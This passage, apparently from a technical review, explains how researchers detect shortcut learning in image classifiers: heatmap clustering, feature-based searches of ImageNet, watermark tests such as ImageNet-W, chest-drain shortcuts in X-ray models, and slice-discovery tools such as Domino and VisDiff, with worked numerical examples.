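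That grain depended on the software that shrank the pictures. When the team switched to a better resizing method, which smooths edges, the detector missed 26% of faults instead of 4%. Blurring every input removed most of the problem. The switch lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, from 0.92 to 0.80 without the blur but only from 0.94 to 0.93 with it.

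### Suspects that people can't see

Inspecting clusters works only if a person can recognize what the heatmaps highlight. For example, a network can often predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although doctors generally can't identify the features it would use. If sex correlates with a diagnosis in the training data, the network can use sex as a shortcut, and a person looking at the heatmaps would see highlighted areas of the brain with no obvious meaning.

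*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing models. Its method, OSCAR, requires a recorded attribute that the auditor already suspects, such as sex. It uses three models: the one under audit, a baseline trained for the same task on data in which sex and diagnosis are balanced, and one trained to predict sex. For each model, a program makes heatmaps of the test images, divides them into regions and ranks the regions by average heat. It then takes each region's median rank across all the images, which gives one ranking per model.

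If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex model. The two could also agree for an innocent reason, such as both relying on the middle of the image because the body is there. One of OSCAR's measures, the partial correlation, removes the agreement that the baseline accounts for. The standard formula is

r = (r_TS − r_TB r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

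where T is the audited model, S the sex model and B the baseline, and r_TS is the ordinary correlation between the rankings of T and S. Suppose r_TS is 0.6, r_TB is 0.7 and r_SB is 0.5. The partial correlation is then about 0.40, so a third of the apparent agreement disappears.

The team tested OSCAR on hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with gender or sex as the suspected shortcut. According to their summary, the correlations changed with how strongly the shortcut was linked to the label in the training data, and could be used to distinguish cues in one place from cues spread across the image. The results were also stable when the team retrained the models or divided the images differently. But two models that use the same part of an image may rely on different features there, and the researchers describe their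 evidence as correlational.

OSCAR produces one map for a whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different pictures. To solve this, a team including some of the same researchers returned to clustering in August 2026. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) calculates the partial correlation separately for every picture. A correlation is a sum with one term for each region, so the terms form a map of where the audited model agrees with the attribute model. A second map shows where it agrees with the baseline, which is presumably where the legitimate evidence is. A program then sorts the pictures into eight groups by their pairs of maps, and a picture can belong partly to several groups.

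The researchers tested this on five datasets in which they had deliberately made an attribute match the label in 80% to 98% of the training pictures. In chest X-rays, the shortcut maps highlighted the area around the breast shadow and the lower parts of the image outside the lungs, while the other maps highlighted the lungs. One group of faces was mostly blond men, who were rare in training, and the model got the hair colour wrong in nine of the group's ten most typical examples. This is an extreme case, because the paper displays the groups with the worst errors. The groups also helped predict errors on new pictures. When the researchers ranked held-out pictures by their groups' error rates, the riskiest fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors.

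Blocking out the shortcut regions had mixed effects. The team measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups, such as women with the disease and men without it. In tissue slides from different hospitals, covering the shortcut regions identified by the group maps widened this gap by about eight to ten points. Changing values inside the network worked better. On the chest X-rays, turning down the shortcut regions and turning up the legitimate ones reduced one network's gap from 36.9 to about 24 points and raised its accuracy by 3.2 points. On skin lesions, the same treatment had no clear effect on one of the two networks. The researchers suggest that traces of staining, scanners and colour settings are spread through the whole image, so there is no single region to suppress.

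A bright spot on these maps can be a region that two models both largely ignore. A region adds to the correlation when both models rank it lower than the third model would predict, as well as when both rank it higher.

### What heatmap clustering depends on

SpRAy can find an artifact only if the model uses it. Running it on several kinds of model should help, since it found the watermark using the Fisher vector classifier and the border using the network. A model's maker could also defeat the method on purpose. Anders and colleagues cite research in which researchers altered a model to produce arbitrary heatmaps without changing its predictions.

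The artifact must also appear in enough pictures. If a fifth of the 274 horse pictures have the watermark, about 55 do, which is plenty for two clusters. An artifact in 2% of them would appear in about five. With six neighbours for each heatmap, each of those five would have to link to at least two heatmaps outside the group, so the group couldn't separate completely.

The artifact should also stay in roughly the same place, because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell. A watermark that moved from corner to corner would produce heatmaps that look nothing alike. Achara and colleagues' grids have a similar weakness, which matters more for birds than for faces and chest X-rays, where everything is in about the same position. JPEG compression has no position. Dividing the score among frequencies might reveal it, as it did the fine grain in the factory pictures, but Kauffmann and colleagues didn't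 test compression.

Finally, someone has to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common and decide whether it is a fault. The watermark and the blue border were easy to judge once people had seen them. Hurdles are harder, and so is water in images of boats. OSCAR and its successor reduce the need to recognise the shared feature by comparing the heatmaps with those of a model trained on a named attribute, but the auditor has to suspect that attribute and have a record of it. SpRAy requires neither, so it could find a border that nobody had thought to look for.

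## Searching a model's learned features across ImageNet

Heatmap clustering separated the watermarked horse images partly because the watermark stayed in one corner. An audit that starts from a network's learned features doesn't depend on position in the same way. In a typical classifier, the second-to-last layer produces an image's features, and the final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. If one feature rises whenever a watermark is present, the images with the highest values for that feature will mostly be watermarked, wherever the mark is. The auditor picks the features that contribute most to a class, shows a person the few images that activate each feature most, and asks whether what those images have in common is part of the object.

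### Five neurons for each class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched a model's learned features across 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used a ResNet-50 with 2,048 neurons in its second-to-last layer, each supplying one feature. Its training included images with small changes meant to cause mistakes. Researchers call networks trained this way robust, and their neurons often respond to things people can recognise.

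Nobody could check 2,048 neurons for every class, so Singla and Feizi ranked them. The importance of neuron j for class i is

IVᵢⱼ = r̄ⱼ(i) × wᵢⱼ

where r̄ⱼ(i) is the neuron's average value over the training pictures that the network assigns to the class, and wᵢⱼ is its weight in the class's score. A neuron with an average of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the typical score, so it outranks one with an average of 0.1 and a weight of 3, which adds 0.3. An earlier method had ranked neurons by how well they predicted the network's errors. That would miss a shortcut that produces right answers, as the watermark did in VOC.

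The top five neurons for each of 232 classes make 1,160 cases. For each case, workers on Mechanical Turk saw the five images where the neuron's value was highest, their heatmaps, and copies that a program had altered to raise that value. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

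The workers decided whether each feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi call the first kind core and the other two spurious. Five workers judged each case, and majority votes marked 160 features in 93 classes as spurious. One example is fingers for the class "band aid".

Five pictures per feature is a small sample, so the researchers also took the 65 pictures with the highest values in each class, about 5% of the class. For every spurious feature, five more workers compared the top five of the 65 with the bottom five. In 152 of the 160 cases, most of the workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both groups, so a decision about five pictures can usually be applied to all 65.

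To test whether an ordinary network used these features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the heatmaps marked. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This test is lenient because it can compare the most damaging spurious feature with the least important core one, but for drakes every spurious feature mattered more than every core feature.

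### Combinations of neurons

A single neuron often responds to several things. Choosing five neurons for each of 1,000 classes means making 5,000 choices from only 2,048 neurons, so each neuron would serve more than two classes on average. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, point out that some neurons are labelled core for one class and spurious for another, though the pictures for the two classes look quite different. The top neurons for one class can also duplicate each other. For "hummingbird", the top five in Singla and Feizi's network all picked out similar pictures, and none revealed the bird feeders that appear in many hummingbird pictures.

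Neuhaus and colleagues look for combinations of neurons instead, separately for each class. They multiply every feature of a picture x by its weight for the class, which gives a list of contributions, ψ(x). These add up to the class's score, apart from a constant. The researchers then compute the principal components of these lists over the class's training pictures. Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the data vary along them. A group of pictures that share something, such as a feeder, tends to stretch the data in a direction of its own. Component l contributes

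αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, vₗ⟩

to the score. Here vₗ is the component's direction, ψ̄ is the class average and 1 is a list of ones. The brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Suppose there are only two neurons, and a picture's contributions exceed the class average by 2 and 1. If the components are v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), then α₁ = 1.4 × 2.0 = 2.8 and α₂ = 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. These add up to 3, the picture's total excess over the class average, and nearly all of that excess comes from the first component, which combines both neurons.

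A program selects ten of the 128 components with the most variation for a person to inspect. For each component, it starts with a plain grey picture and changes the pixels to raise α as far as possible, with a small limit on the total change. It keeps the ten components whose pictures the network assigns to the class most confidently. If one of these pictures looks like a feeder without a bird and the network still confidently labels it "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the label. Neuhaus and colleagues call such a feature harmful.

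A machine learning researcher then reviewed all 1,000 classes. For each component, the researcher looked at the generated picture, the five training pictures with the highest α, and their heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and a second person checked those and rejected 15.

| | Single neurons | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
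| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Features examined per class | 5 | 10 |
| Features examined in all | 1,160 | 10,000 |
| Human judgements | 5,800, plus 800 in the follow-up | 10,000, plus 337 checks |
| Spurious features | 160 | 322 |
| Classes with at least one | 93 | 233 |

One person would need about 178 hours to view all 1.28 million training images at two per second, and about 7,100 hours at 20 seconds each. The component review showed at most 50,000 of them, or 4%. A random sample of 50 per class would also contain 50,000 images, but the review presented images in groups of five that already had something in common, so the reviewer didn't have to find the pattern among unrelated images.

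The method can only find artifacts whose effect varies within a class. If an artifact raised the score equally in every picture of a class, it would be part of the average ψ̄ and no component would show it. Singla and Feizi's ranking uses the average, so it could catch that case. Components can also split or mix concepts, much as neurons do. One hummingbird component showed whole feeders but also responded to red flowers, which parts of the feeders imitate. Another component showed parts of feeders.

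### Pictures with the cue and without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues tested their findings on real photographs. They sorted the nine million pictures in another collection, OpenImages, by α and looked for ones that showed the spurious feature but not the object. The robust network and three ordinary ones all labelled certain pictures of graffiti "freight car" and certain pictures of eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some of the pictures they labelled "hummingbird" showed a bee on a feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

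The researchers selected these examples because the networks got them wrong, so they show that the error happens but not how often. They also show that the features aren't peculiar to the robust network. For a wider comparison, the team collected 75 such pictures for each of 100 features and called the set Spurious ImageNet. A network's score is its AUC for separating these pictures from real test pictures of the class. The robust network scored 0.630, while a large ordinary network, ConvNeXt-L, scored 0.803 when trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.910 when first trained on the larger version. The larger version has classes for some of the cues, such as bird feeders, which may be why training on it first helps. The robust network's score is low partly because it was one of the four networks the team used to select the pictures.

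### Reviewers and definitions

Singla and Feizi's workers judged all five features spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". But a photograph of a space bar normally includes other keys, and a person would also use them to recognise it. Neuhaus and colleagues would count the keys as spurious only if they could trigger "space bar" on their own. They report that Singla and Feizi's method found 630 spurious features in 357 classes across all of ImageNet, about twice the 322 found with their own method. The two searches also used different networks and examined different numbers of features, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

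Differences between individual reviewers are harder to see in these counts. A three-to-two vote on Mechanical Turk counted the same as a unanimous one. Neuhaus and colleagues' second reviewer disagreed with only 4% of the marked components but never saw the other 9,663, so the second review could remove false positives but couldn't recover anything the first reviewer had missed at four or five seconds per component.

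In pictures labelled "puck" or "balance beam", the standard crop often cuts out the object, so a network can get the label right only from the surroundings. Neuhaus and colleagues' repair, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contribution of every spurious component from the score, without retraining. It raised the robust network's AUC on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. The team regards that loss as rather positive, because several of the lost correct answers had relied on spurious features.

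Sparse autoencoders are newer tools meant to produce cleaner features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained on the values inside the first. It converts each list of values into a list that is mostly zeros and can rebuild the original from it. Because few entries are active at a time, each is more likely to stand for one thing. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this method to vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into square patches, and treats the resulting features as hypotheses to test. An auditor could use these features in place of neurons, but people would still need to judge what is spurious.

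*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to automate the judgement. It maps the concepts inside a vision transformer and the links between them, and flags a concept as spurious if the model relies on it for a class but the two rarely appear together in images pooled from three datasets. Neuhaus and colleagues had already flagged both of the paper's example classes, "freight car" and "hummingbird", so the examples are a useful check on the method but a weak test of whether it can find anything new. One of the three datasets is ImageNet, so a cue that is common there could look legitimate.

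### The watermark on the cartons

The best-known artifact in ImageNet is a watermark on pictures of cardboard boxes. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) report that many training pictures in the class "carton" have Chinese writing across the middle that names a carton factory or its contact person. They present the shortcut as their own discovery, though later work also credits Anders and colleagues. Heatmaps from a ResNet-50 highlighted the writing, but were ambiguous because it lay over the box. The team suggests that this overlap may be why earlier researchers missed the shortcut.

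None of the 50 carton pictures in the validation set has the watermark, and the ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all pictures. This low score was a possible sign of the problem, which was harder to detect in VOC because the test pictures had the same artifact as the training pictures. The absence of the watermark from the validation set is slightly surprising, because if 6% of the class had it and the organisers had split the pictures at random, the chance of drawing 50 without it would be under 5%.

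To measure reliance on the shortcut, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times across every picture as a semi-transparent watermark. They report the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes and the change for cartons alone. A model that uses the shortcut should recognise cartons better with the watermark than without it.

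| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark | Change for cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| SWAG, first trained on 3.6 billion pictures | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
| CLIP, trained on 2 billion captioned pictures | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |
| Average of all models in the main comparison | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

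Every model became less accurate overall but more accurate on cartons. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, but Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, the web dataset used to train this version of CLIP. Each of the 50 carton pictures counts for two percentage points, so ResNet-50's gain amounts to 20 more pictures classified correctly and CLIP's to eight more.

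On ResNet-50, the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" by 7.56 points but lowered accuracy by 26.7 points. Most of the lost accuracy therefore probably came from other mistakes, some of them perhaps because the writing covered part of the object. Watermarks with different wording lowered ResNet-50's accuracy less, by about 6 points for Chinese numerals and about 12 for a Korean watermark. The version chosen for ImageNet-W lowered accuracy the most of those tried, so 26.7 points is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical watermark.

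Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested which other classes respond to watermarks in *Mark My Words*. They placed random strings of seven Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters or digits at random positions on 998 ImageNet pictures. For each class in 20 pretrained networks, they measured how well its score separated the marked pictures from the clean ones. The classes most responsive to Latin characters, Hindi characters or digits were obviously connected with text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". The classes most responsive to Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the Chinese watermarks.

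The 285 classes don't necessarily all work like "carton", because a shift in a class's score may not change the network's answer. Chinese characters are also denser than digits, which might account for some of the difference between scripts. Counting the watermarks on ImageNet's pictures of brooms and monitors would show whether those classes have the same fault in their data.

Bykov and colleagues also found a simple way to reduce the influence of watermarks when a developer reuses a network for another task. They ranked DenseNet-161's features by how strongly each responded to Chinese watermarks, and left out the most sensitive ones when training a new final layer. Dropping 0.5% of the features greatly reduced the new classifier's response to watermarks, and dropping 10% had no significant effect on its accuracy.

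### Whether fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Li and colleagues argue that suppressing one shortcut tends to make a model rely more on others. For example, training on pictures repainted in the style of other images can reduce a model's reliance on texture, but the outline of a watermark survives the repainting and can even become clearer. Adding a watermark raised a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 40 points, and raised it by 52 points for a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures. But the watermark lowered overall accuracy by 26.7 points for the standard model and by only 17.3 for the other, so one measure of reliance on the watermark rose while the other fell.

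Their controlled experiment is easier to interpret. UrbanCars is a set of composite pictures labeled by type of car, urban or country. In the training data, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label 95% of the time. One of the remedies they tested, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly, then trains another with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. The table shows accuracy after standard training and after Just Train Twice, with the first model trained for one or two passes through the data.

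| | Only the background is unusual | Only the object is unusual | Both are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Just Train Twice, one pass | 87.8% | 82.6% | 58.3% |
| Just Train Twice, two passes | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |

Each version of the remedy helped with one cue and hurt with the other. But both versions did far better than standard training on the hardest pictures, where both cues are misleading.

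*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of training, in which each cue has a fixed strength. The real object and any shortcuts that agree with the label add to a total, shortcuts that disagree subtract from it, and the classifier is right when the total is positive. Suppose the real object is a car with strength 1, and the shortcuts are the background and a second object, with strength 2 each. With a normal background and an unusual second object, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the answer is right. If training removes the influence of the background, the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the answer is wrong. When both shortcuts are unusual, the same change raises the total from −3 to −1, but the answer is still wrong.

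In this account the second object has no more influence than before, but the background no longer happens to cancel it out. A worse result on one group of pictures therefore doesn't prove that the model relies more on the other shortcut. Alavi proves that in the simplified model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as training neutralises more shortcuts, and reports the same pattern in deep networks. The UrbanCars results also fit this pattern. The proof, however, assumes that the cues are independent of one another given the label.

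Stojnić and colleagues present their results on camera and compression traces as contradicting Li and colleagues. They added one layer to already trained encoders and trained it against a classifier that was trained to predict the JPEG settings from the layer's output. The layer learned to make the classifier fail while keeping the features close to the originals. It also reduced sensitivity to other traces, such as resizing and camera type, and recognition stayed the same or improved slightly.

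The two findings seem compatible because they concern different kinds of cue. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave traces in fine pixel detail, so a network that learns to ignore that detail loses several cues at once. A background and a watermark have much less in common, and replacing the background of a carton picture leaves the writing on the box intact. Even among the invisible traces, making a network less sensitive to one didn't always make it less sensitive to another. Blurring the training pictures made a network noticeably less sensitive to how pictures had been processed, but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera settings.

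## Grouping a model's errors and describing the groups in words

Layer-wise relevance propagation and the search through learned features both require access to a model's inner workings. An auditor who can see only the model's answers can look for what the images it gets wrong have in common. If the errors are concentrated in one slice, a subset of images that share some property, that property may help the auditor find a shortcut.

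### Collapsed lungs without a drain

A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space around a lung, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network for diagnosing chest X-rays that came from work on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain.

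The team then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its positive predictions were right 90% of the time on X-rays with a drain and 60% on those without. If the network had ranked both kinds of pneumothorax against the same healthy X-rays, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91 rather than 0.87, so the comparison groups probably differed.

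The gap matters because a patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. But the gap doesn't prove that the network uses drains to detect pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected better results on X-rays with drains partly because their labels were more reliable, and the pneumothoraces that doctors drain may also be larger and easier to see.

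*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds experimental evidence. The researchers knew of the earlier work on drains and noticed that the share of patients with drains was unusual in the slices where their pneumothorax models did worst. In their data, drains weren't equally common in men and women, and the models performed differently for the two sexes. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were no longer a clue, the performance gap between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the gap. A non-significant gap can still be real, so the result doesn't show that the shortcut caused all of it.

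### Why a common artifact leaves few errors

An artifact that appears in both the training and the test images mostly leads to right answers. It shows up in the errors only when an image has the object without the artifact, or the artifact without the object. The table gives results on 1,000 pneumothoraces for a hypothetical network that finds 95% of those with a drain and 60% of those without.

| Share with a drain | Missed, with a drain | Missed, without a drain | Found overall |
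|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 80 | 88.0% |
| 98% | 49 | 8 | 94.3% |
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |

The network depends equally on drains in every row. In the top row, two thirds of the missed patients have no drain, which a radiologist could well notice. When 98% of patients have a drain, only one in seven of the missed patients has none, and when all patients have a drain, the pattern disappears. The overall score rises as drains become more common.

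A rarer artifact can be just as hard to spot. A reviewer who looked at the VOC horses that the Fisher vector classifier missed would see mostly pictures without the watermark, and nothing in them would suggest one. Watermarked pictures of other things that the classifier mistook for horses would reveal it, but there would be hardly any of those, as in the search for wrong labels.

CXR14 was therefore a favourable case, because a fifth of the pneumothoraces had no drain. These were common enough to produce many errors, but few enough for an expert to notice that the drain was missing.

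### Sorting errors by what the images show

Reading through errors takes an expert's time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried clustering images by the network's features. They used k-means, a simple program that assigns each image to the nearest of a few centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. From the resulting pneumothorax clusters, the team picked one with a high error rate and one with a low error rate. Drains appeared in 17% of the first and 84% of the second. The same procedure failed on bone X-rays, where metal hardware such as screws appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

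This kind of search is called slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a method that takes the model's errors into account during the clustering itself. It has three steps:

1. Embed every image, which means turning it into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, which can embed phrases in the same way and so allows pictures and words to be compared.
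2. Divide the images into slices, so that the images in a slice resemble one another and the model tends to treat them alike.
3. Describe each slice with the best-fitting phrase from a prepared list.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the dataset as a blend of overlapping groups. It chooses the groups that maximise

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ|Sⱼ) P(yᵢ|Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ|Sⱼ)^γ

Here P(Sⱼ) is the relative size of slice j, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its label and ŷᵢ is the model's answer. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and answers count compared with the image's appearance.

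Suppose there are two equally large slices, A and B, of X-rays labelled "pneumothorax", and the network missed 80% of those in A and 10% of those in B. It also missed another pneumothorax, which looks ten times as typical of B as of A. If γ is 0, only appearance counts, and Domino gives A a 9% share of this X-ray. If γ is 1, A's eightfold higher miss rate counts too, so the odds of A to B are 8 to 10 and A's share is 44%. If γ is 2, that factor of eight is squared, which makes the odds 64 to 10 and A's share 86%. With a low γ, the images in a group look alike but may include few errors. Raising γ groups more of the errors together, though they may have nothing else in common.

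To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each problem included a known slice on which a model did badly. Domino found 36% of these slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. For the models that the team trained, a problem qualified only if accuracy on the slice was at least ten points lower than elsewhere. The test therefore leaves out artifacts that cause hardly any errors.

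In some slices the images were rare, in others the labels were often wrong, and in the rest the label was correlated with something else in the picture, as pneumothorax is with drains. On the photographs with such correlations, Domino's clustering did worse than the much simpler method of sorting images by true label and predicted label, which puts all the missed pneumothoraces, for example, in one group. The radiologist did the same with the drains. The result makes sense because when a model relies heavily on one cue, most of its misses will lack that cue, so clustering has little to add.

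The choice of embedding affects what a clustering program can find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that it is paradoxical to look for differences in how images were taken by clustering a network's embeddings, since training pushes networks to ignore those differences. This objection holds for traces that a network does ignore, but a network that uses a trace as a shortcut has to keep it, as the networks in Stojnić and colleagues' compression experiment did. Domino's results agree with this. With trained models, CLIP's embeddings of photographs beat the audited classifier's own features by nearly 15 points overall, but by much less when the slice involved a correlation.

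An auditor looking for a shortcut should therefore cluster the features of the suspect model as well as those of a general one. *Domino* also warns that a tool like this can give developers a false sense of security, because their models may be failing on slices the tool missed.

### Putting the difference into words

Domino describes a slice by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average for the slice's most common class, and choosing the phrase whose embedding best matches what is left. The subtraction keeps it from describing a slice of bird pictures as "bird". In the photographs with correlations, the right phrase ranked first among thousands in 41% of cases and in the top ten in 55%. Domino can't choose a phrase that isn't on its list.

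Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, avoid the list by starting from captions. Their method, Bias-to-Text, has a program write a sentence about each misclassified image in a class, and another program extracts the keywords. Each keyword a then gets a score,

s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, right)

where sim is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the word and the images that the classifier got wrong or right. A word that fits both groups equally well scores about zero.

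The researchers tried the method on a classifier known to confuse water birds with land birds because of their backgrounds. For water birds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "bird" scored −0.09. For blond people in a hair-colour classifier, "man" scored 1.06 because the classifier tended to miss blond men. The method also found errors the researchers hadn't known about. CLIP misclassified ants on flowers as bees, and some ImageNet pictures labelled "fly" actually showed bees.

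Kim and colleagues note that the keywords name the opposite of the cue. The hair classifier relied on signs that the person was a woman, so its errors were on men. This works well when images without the cue share another feature that a caption would mention. A blond person who isn't a woman is usually a man, and a water bird away from water may be in a forest. But horse pictures without a watermark have no such feature in common, so their captions would contain no clue about the watermark.

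Words with negative scores can be more informative here. "Actress" scored −1.63 for blond people, so it fitted the classifier's correct answers better than its errors. "Watermark" might also get a negative score for the VOC horses, but the method takes its words only from captions of misclassified pictures, where a watermark would seldom appear. An auditor could look for such words by captioning the correctly classified pictures too. Kim and colleagues warn that captioning programs trained on pictures from the web may not describe medical images informatively, so a caption of a chest X-ray might not mention a drain.

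*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents VisDiff, a program that compares any two sets of images, with or without a classifier. VisDiff captions 20 random images from each set and gives the captions to the language model GPT-4, which proposes differences. It repeats this several times with new samples. VisDiff then uses CLIP to measure how well every image in both sets fits each proposed description, and ranks the descriptions by their AUC for telling the two sets apart. It discards descriptions for which the difference between the sets isn't statistically significant.

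The team tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets whose main difference they knew. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people practising yoga versus people meditating in the mountains, its top answer scored 61% on average and the best of its top five scored 80%, with half credit for partial matches. Real groups of errors are rarely so clear-cut, so the team also mixed the sets. When 30% of the images in each set came from the other, the score for the top answer on the hardest pairs fell from 63% to 49%.

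VisDiff has found at least one artifact that its developers hadn't expected. When they used it to compare images from two versions of Stable Diffusion, one of the top differences was that the newer version produced more "images with frames or borders". They checked random samples and used edge detection to confirm that white borders were more common. A detector trained to recognize generated images could easily learn to use such borders as a cue.

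VisDiff would probably have more difficulty finding the watermark on the VOC horses. If it compared horse pictures with the rest of the dataset, a sample of 20 horses would include at least two watermarks about 93% of the time. But the captions would have to mention the watermarks, and the resulting description would have to rank well. Even a perfect watermark detector would have an AUC of only 0.6, because four fifths of the horses have no watermark. Descriptions such as "horses", "riders" and "show jumping" would all rank higher. If VisDiff instead compared the horses that a classifier recognised with those it missed, "horses" would no longer distinguish the two groups, but the AUC for the watermark could still be modest.

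VisDiff's descriptions need checking even when they sound convincing. When it compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later test set built by a similar procedure, its top description of the newer pictures was "photos taken from Instagram". Dunlap and colleagues think this reflects when people took the photographs, because some of the newer ones date from the years when Instagram was growing quickly. That is a reasonable guess, but CLIP measures only whether a picture looks like an Instagram photograph, not where it came from.

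The researchers tested another description more thoroughly. VisDiff's top differences for ImageNet pictures that two networks both misclassified included "people interacting with objects". The researchers used a separate program to find pictures with people, and chose classes in which about half the pictures had them. The two networks were 2.7 and 3.6 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with people. This effect is small, but an average over many classes can hide a shortcut that matters in a few of them, and the effect of people does differ by class. They help models recognise a tench and seem to hinder them elsewhere.

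### What newer models find and what they make up

More recent methods also separate proposing from checking. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) builds a structured description of each image set as a whole and gives these descriptions to VisDiff's proposer instead of individual captions. This improved results in five of six comparisons. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers programs that locate or outline objects, reverses the order of slice discovery. A language model first suggests why a program might fail, including reasons that involve how objects relate to one another. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then finds the cases that fit, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common among them.

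Starting with a hypothesis can help find artifacts that don't stand out in a cluster or a caption. A language model's hypotheses might include watermarks if its training text discussed them, but would be less likely to include a strip of blue padding above an aeroplane, which nobody had reported before Lapuschkin and colleagues found it.

It is hard to judge how well current models do this because there is little to test them on. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026), which applies the approach to pictures taken from cars, singles out two datasets for testing it, VisDiff's own and MetaShift. Dunlap and colleagues report that MetaShift contains a significant amount of noise. Most of VisDiff's pairs began as sentences written by GPT-4, which the team turned into image searches. The differences are therefore of the kind that people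 put into words, and a high score is weak evidence that a model can find faint marks in a corner.

The usual scores can't measure invented differences either. *VDiff-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can spot differences between two pictures, criticises an earlier benchmark for comparing the wording of a model's answer with a reference answer. Such scores don't clearly distinguish differences the model missed from those it reversed or made up. For example, a score that counts only the individual words two answers share would treat "watermarks on horses but not on cars" and "watermarks on cars but not on horses" as identical.

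VisDiff's significance test catches some invented differences, but not all. According to *ImageSet2Text*, the original program collects 30 proposals in three rounds. Even if the two sets didn't differ, a 5% threshold would let through one or two of the 30 on average, unless the program corrected for the number of tests. The test would be more trustworthy if the ranking used only images held out from the proposal step. An auditor can then mark which images have the suspected feature and make the same table of four counts as for any other cue.

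### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Many slice discovery tools leave the description to a person, who looks at a group of images and guesses where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether those guesses are right. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and collected pictures of five kinds of object, including aeroplanes and broccoli. Domino and another algorithm, PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices of these pictures. For comparison, the researchers made 20 groups of misclassified pictures chosen at random.

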